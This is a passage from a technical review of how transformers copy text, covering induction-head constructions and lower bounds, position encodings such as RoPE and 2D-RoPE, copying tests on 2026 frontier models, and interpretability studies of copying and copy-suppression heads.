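| Doubling windows | about log₂ k | 1 | nothing | at most 2k(S + 1) + S |
| Weighted window, 2024 | 3 | 1 | feed-forward network, layer normalisation | proportional to S |
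| Weighted window, 2025 | 2 | 1 | feed-forward network, layer normalisation | 6S + 3 |

The first three come from Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues. In the first, each of k heads copies the token at a different distance, so the second-layer score is the number of matching tokens. In the example with k = 2, the B at position 4 scores 2 and no other position scores more than 1.

The second construction uses more layers instead of more heads. In the first layer, a head attends equally to the current token and the one before it. In the next layer, the head attends to the current position and the one two places back, and in the layer after that, to the current position and the one four places back. Each layer therefore doubles the stretch of text that a vector covers. Each vector also keeps its earlier contents, so later matrices can separate the tokens by subtraction. The final layer then compares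 whole stretches of text.

The third needs only three layers for any k, because it encodes the whole stretch of k tokens as one weighted average. The first head gives the current token a weight of 1, the one before it 3, the one before that 9 and so on, up to a common factor. For k = 2, the code for CA is (1, 3) in the coordinates for A and C. The second layer computes the same kind of code for the tokens before each position, and the third layer compares the two codes.

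With a plain dot product, the head would attend more to CC than to an exact match. The dot product of (1, 3) with itself is 10, but with the code for CC, (0, 4), it is 12. Layer normalisation prevents this by scaling the codes to the same length, so that the exact match scores 1 and CC scores 0.95.

The fourth construction, from *What One Cannot, Two Can*, saves a layer by having the feed-forward network compute one code from the other. To move the window forward by one token, the network adds the current token and removes the oldest. The oldest token has more weight than all the others combined, so a threshold can identify it.

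The weighted codes use fewer heads and layers but need more precision. For k = 20, the newest token gets one part in 1.7 billion of the weight. Both weighted constructions need a number of bits proportional to k plus the logarithm of the text length.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues also give evidence that attention alone cannot achieve the same savings. They assume that attention in every layer except the last depends only on position, as in all the constructions above. Under this assumption, a two-layer attention-only model needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer to match k tokens. With one head per layer, the model needs more than 1 + log₂(k − 2) layers. Earlier heads that respond to the content of the text might avoid these limits.

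Under that assumption, attention-only models with one head per layer fail from k = 4 with two layers and from k = 6 with three. Yet when Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained standard transformers with one head per layer, two layers learned sequences of order 4 and three layers learned order 8, the highest they tried. The feed-forward networks and layer normalisation probably explain the difference. In a two-layer model trained on order 3, *What One Cannot, Two Can* found that first-layer weights increased with distance over the three previous tokens and then dropped to zero, as the weighted code requires.

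### Similar contexts

The same circuit can respond to similar tokens as well as identical ones. Xu and colleagues use a definition based on work by Wang and colleagues from 2024, in which the output is a weighted average of the earlier tokens' vectors. The weight of token s is proportional to

exp(xₙ · xₛ₋₁ / σ − m(n − s))

The first term compares the current token with the predecessor of token s, and the second gives more weight to recent text. If "kitten" and "cat" have similar vectors, then after "The kitten purred. The cat" this head gives "purred" some weight. As σ gets smaller, vectors must be more similar to count as a match.

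Two layers with one head each can approximate this function on texts of any length, using vectors twice as wide as the token vectors. The error comes from the first head, which cannot put all its attention weight on the previous token. This error shrinks like e⁻ᵖ, where p measures how steeply the first head's scores fall with distance.

Wang and colleagues extend the definition in two ways. The first compares the last several tokens instead of only the last one, which requires more heads in the first layer. The second allows similarity measures other than the dot product, with a feed-forward network to help compute them.

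Exact repeats become rarer as the match gets longer, so longer matches are not always better. If the next token depends only on the token three places back, a head that requires a match on all three preceding tokens finds fewer examples to count than one that matches only that token. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses a model with two attention layers whose induction head compares only selected earlier positions. The paper proves that training on Markov sequences leads to a selection rule that weighs how informative a set of positions is against how complex it is.

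### Induction in one layer with altered keys

If the second head needs only a different input, anything that adds the previous token to the keys should make the first layer unnecessary. Xu and colleagues tested this with a change they call KV shifting. Each head mixes the key and value at every position with those from the position before:

new key at j = α₁ kⱼ + α₂ kⱼ₋₁

new value at j = β₁ vⱼ + β₂ vⱼ₋₁

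The four coefficients are trainable. If α₁ and β₂ are 0 and the other two are 1, each token keeps its own value but uses its predecessor's key. A single head with these coefficients computes the function from the last section exactly, and it needs a width equal to that of the token vectors, which is half the width the two-layer construction uses.

In an experiment with 8,000 tokens and random sequences that followed the induction rule, a standard one-layer model struggled to learn the task. Two standard layers learned it perfectly. One layer with KV shifting did too, and needed far fewer training steps. Using four standard layers did not speed up learning. When Xu and colleagues reduced the width to 8, the two-layer standard model did very badly, which fits the idea that storing two tokens in one vector takes extra room. KV shifting made no difference on a task that required memorising about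 200 fixed three-token sequences, so its advantage seems specific to lookups in the context.

They also trained language models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster convergence than with standard attention. Those gains could have causes besides induction.

Maitra's momentum attention works similarly but does not change the values. Its score subtracts the comparison between the current token and a candidate's predecessor, so the QK circuit has to reverse the sign.

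All of this is consistent with the lower bound for one layer. In that proof, Alice can summarise her tokens because each key depends only on its own token and position. With shifted keys, the key for Alice's bit fᵢ depends on eᵢ, which only Bob has, so she cannot compute her message. The shift acts as a previous-token head whose attention pattern is fixed in advance.

Another variant leaves the keys unchanged and runs a layer's two heads in sequence, so that the second can read the first one's output. In one experiment, small models read repeating blocks of 16 to 48 random tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 256. When the two heads ran in parallel, the loss on the repeated part levelled off at about 2.8, equivalent to guessing among about 16 equally likely tokens. These models had learned to attend broadly to the region one block back, but did not find the exact token.

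When the heads ran in sequence, the model learned induction slightly earlier in training than an ordinary two-layer model, though the two-layer model eventually reached a lower loss. The second head in the sequential model seems to work by matching tokens, since its QK circuit gave them high scores and corrupting its key input did more damage than corrupting its queries or values. Exact repetition would also have allowed the model to copy by position once it had determined the block length. The sequential model has the parameters of one layer but performs two rounds of attention, and the lower bound applies only to a single round.

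## Copying whole strings

Repeated induction can copy a whole string, but when a phrase occurs several times in the string, the model must also track how much it has copied.

Suppose a prompt contains a string of n tokens followed by b separator tokens, and the model has to copy the string and then stop. After writing k tokens, it needs token k + 1 of the original, which is n + b − 1 places before the last token it wrote. With one separator, that is 10 places back for a string of 10 tokens and 1,000 places back for a string of 1,000. A previous-token head can always attend one place back, but no single distance works for copying strings of every length.

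In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two methods of copying a string. A position-based method works out how many tokens have been copied so far, k, and retrieves token k + 1 of the original. A context-based method takes the last few tokens of the copy, finds the same tokens in the original and outputs the token that came next. The context-based method does not depend on the string's length, but it can fail when part of the string repeats.

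For example, suppose a model is copying "12 Oak Road, 15 Elm Road, 19 Ash Road" and compares the last two tokens. After it has written "12 Oak Road,", it finds "Road" and a comma twice in the original, followed first by 15 and then by 19. If it prefers the later match, it writes 19 and leaves out Elm Road. Comparing three tokens would solve this, because "Oak Road," occurs only once. But however many tokens the model compares, some strings contain longer repeats.

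### Copying by n-gram lookup

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) construct a two-layer transformer that copies by matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. First-layer heads that attend only to the most recent tokens combine them into a code, and an induction head in the second layer matches these codes.

For an alphabet of D tokens, this model needs a width proportional to n log D and handles strings of up to Dⁿ tokens. The maximum length therefore grows exponentially with the size of the model, including its number of heads. Its error rate is below the probability that the string contains the same n-gram twice. If every token is random and all are equally likely, that probability is less than

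L² / Dⁿ

where L is the length of the string. For 1,000 random lowercase letters and n = 6, the bound is about 0.3%. For 1,000 random bits, the same n gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing, and it takes n = 30 to bring it below 0.1%. A string made of one repeated letter contains the same n-gram many times, so no choice of n helps.

Trained models seem to use a similar method. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters on random strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Accuracy fell gradually as the strings got longer. Models with an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which lets some heads see only the last few tokens, did best. When the test strings contained repeated n-grams, copying failed once the repeats were long enough.

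Accuracy can also drop suddenly as strings get longer. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), pretrained models fine-tuned on random strings of up to 50 tokens stayed near 100% accuracy on somewhat longer strings. Their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length, which differed between models.

### Why one head cannot use a fixed distance

A position encoding is shift-invariant if the attention score between two tokens depends only on the tokens and the distance between them. Rotary encoding (RoPE) is shift-invariant, and so is ALiBi, which lowers scores in proportion to distance. Wen and colleagues state a theorem that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant encoding, or with no position encoding, can copy all binary strings of up to five tokens.

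The conflict is easiest to see when one copying head's output alone decides the answer. Each 0 or 1 the head attends to pushes the answer towards that digit. In the table, a slash separates the original string from the copy so far.

| Input | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| 0 0 1 / 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 / 1 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 0 / 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 / 0 0 | 0 |

The last token is 0 in every row, so the query is always the same. As in the earlier proofs, we can ignore the softmax denominator because it is positive. Let g(d) be how far the remaining sum moves towards 1 when the token d places back changes from 0 to 1. For a copying head, g(d) is always positive.

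The first input has a 1 three places back, while the second has a 1 five places back and another one place back. All their other tokens are the same. The first must produce the higher sum, so

g(3) > g(5) + g(1)

In the longer strings, the correct source is five places back. The third input has its 1 there, and the fourth has it three places back, so

g(5) > g(3)

The head would have to score a distance of three highest for short strings and a distance of five highest for longer ones. It cannot do both, because its scores do not depend on the string's length.

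This argument covers only a single copying head, and Wen and colleagues also define rotary attention with just one head. The theorem could not hold for every one-layer model at such short lengths, because many heads could each read the token at a different distance and together pass the whole prompt to a large feed-forward network.

### Counting from a marker

In a two-layer model, the first layer can measure each token's distance from a marker, and the second can match these distances. Wen and colleagues prove that two layers with RoPE can copy binary strings at a constant width. If the overall size of the weights is limited to ρ, the maximum string length is on the order of ρ²/log ρ.

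*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different two-layer construction that also stops correctly. It counts the position of each original token from a start marker and of each copied token from a copy marker. A first-layer head attends entirely to the relevant marker and rotates the marker's value vector by an angle that depends on the token's distance from the marker. Standard RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so it changes how much attention each token gets but not the value vector that the head copies from it.

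A rotation that repeats every p positions gives the remainder when the distance is divided by p. Several heads with different prime periods can together identify a position. With periods 2, 3 and 5, for example, position 7 has the remainders 1, 1 and 2. To find the next token, the second layer advances each remainder by one step and attends to the position with remainders 0, 2 and 3. By the Chinese remainder theorem, position 8 is the only match from 0 to 29. After the last token, the same rule finds the marker at the end of the original, and the model stops.

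For strings of up to N tokens, the construction needs a width proportional to log N / log log N and a number of bits proportional to log log N. It never compares tokens, so it works even when tokens repeat.

Guo and colleagues trained a small version with periods 5, 7, 11 and 13 on strings of up to 2,000 letters, and compared it with larger models that used standard encodings. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted every letter and the stopping point for strings of about 2,000 letters. At each step, the models received the correct copy so far, so one mistake could not cause others.

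| Position encoding | Layers | Random letters | Long runs of letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| RoPE | 6 | 97% | 81% | 26% |
| ALiBi | 6 | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 6 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| One fixed vector per position | 6 | 97% | 1% | 3% |
| Rotated values | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model with rotated values also copied strings of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly. The remainders repeat after 5,005 positions, the product of the model's periods. At a length of 5,008, its accuracy on random letters was 0.35%, which is strong evidence that it had learned to use the remainders. When Guo and colleagues applied the same rotations to the queries and keys instead, the model copied no string of 2,000 letters without error. If the string was a single repeated letter, it predicted every letter correctly but did not stop.

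Guo and colleagues also prove that rounding prevents some models from stopping correctly. In bfloat16, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. The same can happen when a head adds up the contributions of identical tokens. The proof covers models in which position affects each attention score only by adding a number that stops changing beyond some distance. After enough repeats of a letter, another copy leaves the logits unchanged. A model that wrote the last letter correctly will therefore write it again instead of stopping.

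Extra precision helps, but extra width does not. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a running sum of ones stops increasing only at about 16.8 million. If a model keeps its softmax sums in that format, this effect is unlikely to explain failures on strings of a few hundred letters.

### Rows and columns

Wen and colleagues remove the dependence on length by giving each token a row and a column. Their encoding, 2D-RoPE, starts a new row after every line break and counts columns from the start of the row. Half of the head's dimensions encode differences between rows, and the other half differences between columns.

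| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input: | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | Output: | 0 | 1 | | |

The last token in the copy is in row 1, column 2, and the next token to copy is in row 0, column 3. The source is always one row up and one column to the right, however long the string is. A single head can learn this fixed step, so with this encoding the model doesn't need another layer for counting.

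In the construction by Wen and colleagues, all tokens have the same query and key before rotation, so the scores depend only on rows and columns. The head gives the correct source more than half of the attention. The value vectors of the tokens 0 and 1 point in opposite directions, and those of all other tokens are zero, so the source determines the answer. With random rotation speeds, the construction most likely copies every binary string of up to ρ^(d/12) tokens, where d is the head dimension and ρ again limits the size of the weights.

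A second theorem, about learning, covers the weights with the lowest possible loss on strings of up to L tokens, subject to a sufficiently large limit on each weight. Under further assumptions, these weights probably also copy every string of up to L^(√d/2) tokens, which is L⁶ when d is 144. The theorem does not prove that training finds these weights.

In experiments, training found weights that generalised to longer strings. Wen and colleagues trained models on binary strings of up to 100 tokens. Every token in a string had the same chance of being a 1, but this chance varied from 5% to 95% between strings, so many strings contained long runs. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE and two heads perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times the training length. Models with 12 layers copied perfectly up to about 100 times the training length. With standard encodings, even 12-layer models did not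 generalise reliably.

A small two-layer RoPE model seemed to mix both methods. Its first layer attended partly to the markers around the string, as position-based copying would require, and partly to tokens at a fixed distance, as in context matching. On a string the model failed to copy, the second-layer head attended to nearby wrong tokens as well as the right ones. On strings longer than those in training, the first layer's attention to the markers became irregular.

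Wen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then on binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models on strings of the same kind.

| Test length | RoPE | 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2K | 26.8% | 100% |
| 4K | 0% | 92.0% |
| 8K | 0% | 61.8% |

The 2D-RoPE model copied better without losing accuracy on common-sense questions, where it scored 46.8% against 45.9%. But the method relies on line breaks, and it lost most of its advantage when an asterisk separated the original from the copy. A variant that learns where to start new rows still generalised.

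### Repeated tokens in pretrained models

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested a formal prediction about which copying tasks transformers can learn to perform on strings longer than those they were trained on. The prediction depends on whether the task can be solved in C-RASP[pos], a restricted programming language that mirrors operations transformers can perform. Huang and colleagues had proved that if a program in this language solves a task, a model trained in a certain idealised way will generalise to longer inputs. Experiments, rather than a proof, support the prediction that models will fail to generalise when no such program exists.

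A program exists for copying strings in which every token is different, but not for strings with repeats. The theory predicts that copying a string backwards will generalise as well as copying it forwards. It also predicts that finding the token after the first occurrence of a repeated word will generalise, but that finding the token after its last occurrence, as in the induction task, will not.

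Veitsman and colleagues first tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion on strings of 10 to 50 tokens, with examples in the prompt but no further training. All the models were better at copying forwards than backwards. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly in the forward direction, but did badly at looking up a repeated token, even when the task specified its first occurrence. The theory is about generalising beyond the training length, and these models had probably seen much longer texts in training, so the results don't refute it.

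The predicted weakness appeared when the models had to copy longer texts, which were meaningless, Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. In the nearly complete copies, Veitsman and colleagues found that errors almost always began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph, as the comma is in the list of addresses.

Veitsman and colleagues then trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on individual tasks with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It copied strings without repeats perfectly in both directions, so the difference between forwards and backwards copying came from the original training. Accuracy fell on strings with repeats and on last-occurrence lookups, but not on first-occurrence lookups. All of these results match the prediction. For strings such as commit hashes or DNA sequences, where one wrong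 character matters, the researchers suggest giving the model a copy-and-paste tool.

### Copying tests in 2026

Between 11 and 14 June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. The models had to copy binary strings of 128 to 4,095 tokens and turn lists of 200 to 500 numbers into Python lists. The numbers came from repeating signals, such as a triangle wave. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones.

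To test the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string was 1,000 letters long, then changed some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus made more mistakes when more of the blocks remained intact. All the strings had the same length, so length cannot explain the difference.

On the binary strings, the 1.4-billion-parameter 2D-RoPE model did much better than the commercial models, but it had been trained specifically on copying. Qwen3-8B, a larger model with standard RoPE, is a fairer comparison because it was given the same copying training, and it still failed.

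Guo and colleagues reported similar failures in October 2026. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly, but often stopped too early or too late on repeated ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters. It returned no answer in 69 of 250 trials with a single repeated letter and in 43 of 250 with long runs, but always returned one for random letters.

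In both sets of tests, DeepSeek and Qwen ran with written reasoning switched off, so their results measure how well they copy when they cannot count the letters first.

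## What heads in trained language models do

Researchers look for the heads that copy in a trained model by scoring every head on a few standard tests. A single test can mislead, because a head may do different things in different texts and several heads may share one function.

### Testing for copying and induction

In the first test, Olsson and colleagues take a sequence of 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, and repeat it four times. An induction head at the second A in [A][B] … [A] should attend to B. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention weight it puts on such tokens. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by attending to words that often go together. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies a similar test with 50 tokens to Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads.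 About 3% of the heads scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

The score does not show how a head finds B. When a block of 25 tokens repeats, B is always 24 places back, so a head that attended to that fixed distance would score as well as one that matches tokens. Varying the block length would distinguish the two. Heads that match tokens may also use different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second method, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts this position by one and attends to B, so B's vector does not need to store its predecessor.

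The test can also miss copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on prefix-matching attention. The scores fell at two penalty strengths, but the models still learned to repeat random tokens. In one example, the model read the information from positions next to the expected ones. This is possible because earlier heads can copy B's identity into a neighbouring vector.

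The second test measures a head's direct effect on the logits. Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the unembedding and compare how much the output raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the logits of the other tokens in the sequence. This copying score runs from −1 to 1, and in small attention-only models it agrees well with the eigenvalue score. It can be too low for a head whose output later layers transform, because it leaves out indirect effects.

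The third test is to remove the head, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and see how the predictions change. Olsson and colleagues mostly recorded all the attention weights first, then ran the model again without the head but with the recorded weights. This measures what the head adds to the vectors, but not how it affects where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant in this version of the test even if an induction head depends on it.

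Removing a head gives causal evidence, but feed-forward networks make the results harder to interpret. Removal can disrupt a later feed-forward network by changing its usual input, even if the head had no real role in the task. But if either of two heads is enough for the network to work, removing only one may change little.

Researchers can also replace a head's attention with a simple rule and measure how much performance remains. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported such a test on two-layer attention-only models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter came from attention that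 these rules do not describe.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues used these tests to argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which they define as better prediction later in a text. They measured it by comparing a model's loss, or prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens. They studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The small models had one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, and some had no feed-forward networks.

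In every model with more than one layer, induction heads and most of the in-context learning appeared during the same short period of training. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models developed neither, but when Olsson and colleagues let each key blend with the previous token's key, much as in KV shifting, one-layer models developed in-context learning too.

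The strongest evidence comes from removing heads in the small models, which was done more than 50,000 times. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. With the attention weights held fixed, the logits in these models are nearly a sum of the heads' contributions, so removing a head reliably measures its share. Olsson and colleagues consider the same evidence only suggestive in small models with feed-forward networks.

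They did not remove heads from the large models, because the compute required grows faster than the size of the model. For those models, they relied on the timing and on examples. The table shows three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model.

| What the head does | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats text literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
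| Matches abstract patterns | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The pattern-matching head received two-word lines, each line followed by a number that labels its type, such as a month and then an animal. After "January bird", it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", a line of the same type, and not to the label of "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. All three heads also copy random sequences, so passing the induction test does not mean that a head only repeats tokens. But three examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads. Olsson and colleagues also note that other kinds of cooperation between heads could have developed at the same time.

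### One head with several behaviours

In one study, researchers examined head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1, the second layer, counting from zero) of a four-layer attention-only model on text from the training data. They collected about 5 million rows of attention weights, one per query position, from 5,000 samples of web text and code. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour explained at least 95% of the pattern.

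The head most often attended to the last few tokens, like an imprecise previous-token head. In other places it acted as an induction head, attended to an earlier line with deeper indentation, or attended to the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which probably left it with little effect. Many rows fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of the rows at two kinds of line break in code.

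The researchers then wrote prompts that brought out three of the behaviours. At the position where the head showed each behaviour, they redirected all its attention to the start token.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
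| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Redirecting the head's attention at other positions changed little, so the model depended on each behaviour in these prompts. But the prompts were chosen to show the behaviours, so the drops do not measure how much the head matters in ordinary text.

The researchers could not explain how the head switches between behaviours. One simple possibility is that it adds a score for position to a score for an induction match. If the previous token gets 5 for its position and an induction match gets 10, the head attends to the match when there is one and to the previous token otherwise. Both rules would have to fit into the same short query and key vectors.

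### A head that suppresses copying

A head can also lower the probability that the model will predict a token the head attends to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small (L10H7). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has just appeared. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

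The weights support this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. The query depends on the token the model is about to predict, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the highest-scoring key belongs to that same token. A first-layer head can't work this way because the model hasn't yet formed a prediction for it to use.

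These figures assume that each query and key contains information about only one token, which is rarely true in real text. McDougall and colleagues therefore also tested a reduced version of the head on web text. It kept contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and it could only lower the logit of the token it attended to. The reduced head reproduced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

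On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the logit of the token that should come next, more than any other head in the model does. This is probably because induction heads in earlier layers have already predicted that token. A test based only on attention could misclassify L10H7 as an induction head, even though it lowers the logit that an induction head would raise.

It is unclear why such heads form. Without L10H7's direct effect, GPT-2 small changes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may prevent serious mistakes. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that it may correct earlier heads that copy too readily.

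Copy suppression also makes removal tests less reliable. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "John", mainly because three heads copy that name. When McDougall and colleagues removed these heads, later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and another suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress. Backup heads also compensated by attending more to "John" and copying it. Removal tests therefore measure a head's effect after the rest of the model has adjusted, and can understate what the head normally does.

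### Copying tokens and copying words

A model can copy a word one token at a time or as a unit. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy in each way in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They placed a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" split into "w", "ax" and "wing", after a string of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens so that "w" should come next. They inserted one head's output at that point into a run on a second prompt, where the earlier text gave the model nothing to copy. If "ax", the token after the next one, became more likely, the head had probably carried information about the whole word.

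They found token-copying heads with a similar test, which used random tokens and measured only the next token. Few of the top heads appeared on both lists. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token, "window", while concept heads attend to its last, "ane", where earlier layers have usually gathered information about the whole word.

In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads impaired different tasks from removing concept heads. Each prompt listed ten items and then began a matching list, such as translations or exact copies. Without the top token heads, the model could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the top concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Either set alone was enough to copy English words. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked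 the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead. In a similar test, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression that did the same thing.

Some heads seem to do both jobs. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b ranks third for token copying but also attends noticeably to the ends of words. Removing token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, an older open model.

Feucht and colleagues also distinguished concept heads from function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. Transferring the output of concept heads between translation prompts changed the meaning of the word the model produced but not its language, while transferring the output of function-vector heads changed the language but not the meaning. Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that function-vector heads, not token induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt.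 Learning from a few examples is a narrower measure of in-context learning than the one Olsson and colleagues used, so the two claims do not directly conflict.

### Behaviours shared between heads

Several heads may also share a single behaviour. In what researchers at Anthropic call attention superposition, a layer has more behaviours than heads, so each behaviour uses several heads and each head contributes to several behaviours. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described their attempts to separate these behaviours.

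The researchers first trained a replacement layer with many more heads to imitate one layer of a language model. They added a penalty that favoured heads with low-rank QK and OV circuits, hoping each head would learn one simple behaviour. Some heads did learn skip trigrams or induction, but the results were messy. The researchers had trouble running so many heads efficiently and had no clear way to compare the many possible training objectives. They think the approach could work, so this failure is not evidence against the existence of separate behaviours.

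They then gave up on learning new attention patterns and reused the existing ones. They trained a model with 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature moves information using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Some loss was to be expected, because a mixture can always imitate a single head. But the restricted features also attended more often between apparently unrelated tokens, which is better evidence that the heads share work.

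Heads in different layers may also share work. A single model of two layers needed about half as many active features as separate models of each layer. Neither method explains why the heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain this by breaking attention scores down into simple pairs of query and key features, but they could not reproduce the patterns accurately with few active pairs.

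He, Wang and colleagues (2025) did manage to train a wide replacement layer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with about 6,000. Each new head writes in only one direction, and at most 64 are active at any token. Many had narrow jobs, such as induction for last names. One performed induction only for the word "you", work that two of the original induction heads had shared almost equally. The group estimates that at least about a quarter of the new heads do work that several original heads share.

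However, the separation is incomplete. Shortening the new heads' queries and keys reduced performance, so He and colleagues kept the original length and made groups of 64 heads share the same attention scores. Most of the new heads were inactive. The researchers also did not find pairs of heads that work together across layers, as a previous-token head and an induction head do.

Trained models may spread a task across more heads than it needs. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 small on a prompt that required it to copy a letter from an earlier string. Explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 of its 144 heads. They then trained the model further with a penalty on the number of attention connections, leaving 0.22% of them active. Its average loss on ordinary text rose from 3.48 to about 3.50,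 but the copying task now took nine heads. The counts are approximate because the researchers ranked the heads one at a time, which can misjudge heads that back each other up. The extra training also changed the model, so those nine heads may not have done the same work before it.

### What a limit on one head says about a whole model

Several heads may together perform a task that a single head provably cannot, even if none of them appears to solve it alone. For example, two heads together can solve endpoint selection, but a researcher who tested them separately would find two simple positional copying heads, one for each candidate.

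The same is true of limits on rank. An OV circuit in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 64, but if all 12 heads in a layer attend to the same token, their combined effect can have a rank of up to 768. The layer may therefore copy a vocabulary that no single one of its heads could.

Limits on a whole layer still apply when several heads split a task, because the proofs add up the contributions of all the heads. But these proofs assume that each input vector depends on a single token and its position. L10H7's input vectors have passed through ten earlier layers, so the one-layer results do not limit what it can compute from the original text.

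The limits can also overestimate what a trained head can do. They assume that every dimension is available for one task, but head 1.4 has to fit at least three behaviours into the same queries and keys. A head with several behaviours may not have the 16 dimensions that a construction needs to recognise a token.

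## What the limits imply for learning

A model can learn a task it can represent only if the training examples distinguish the right function from the others the model could compute and if the training procedure finds weights that fit those examples.

### How many examples are enough

A flexible model needs more data, because more of the functions it can compute will fit a given set of examples by accident. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. N inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, have 2ᴺ possible patterns of answers. If the model can produce every pattern by changing its weights, it can fit any answers on these inputs, even random ones. The VC dimension is the largest N for which such a set of inputs exists.

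To reach an error rate of ε on new inputs from the same source, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε. This assumes that some setting of the weights gives the right output on every input, and that the learner picks weights that fit all the examples.

In a layer with a fixed query token and a linear readout, one head computes exactly the linear threshold functions. On two bits, it can produce all eight labelings of the inputs 00, 01 and 10, but not all sixteen labelings of the four inputs, because XOR is not a linear threshold function. Its VC dimension is therefore 3, and on n bits it is n + 1.

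For more than one head, Rajaraman and colleagues show that k heads can compute at most 2^O(kn²) functions of n bits, at any width and precision. Their theorem does not state a bound on the VC dimension, but one can be inferred from it. If k heads can produce all 2ᴺ patterns of answers on some N inputs, they can compute at least 2ᴺ different functions, so N is at most O(kn²). The VC dimension is the largest such N, so it has the same bound.

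Counting the patterns on those N inputs directly gives a tighter bound. The answers are the signs of N polynomials of degree at most k + 1 in about 4kn variables. By Warren's theorem, the number of patterns is at most about

(C(k + 1)N / 4kn)^(4kn)

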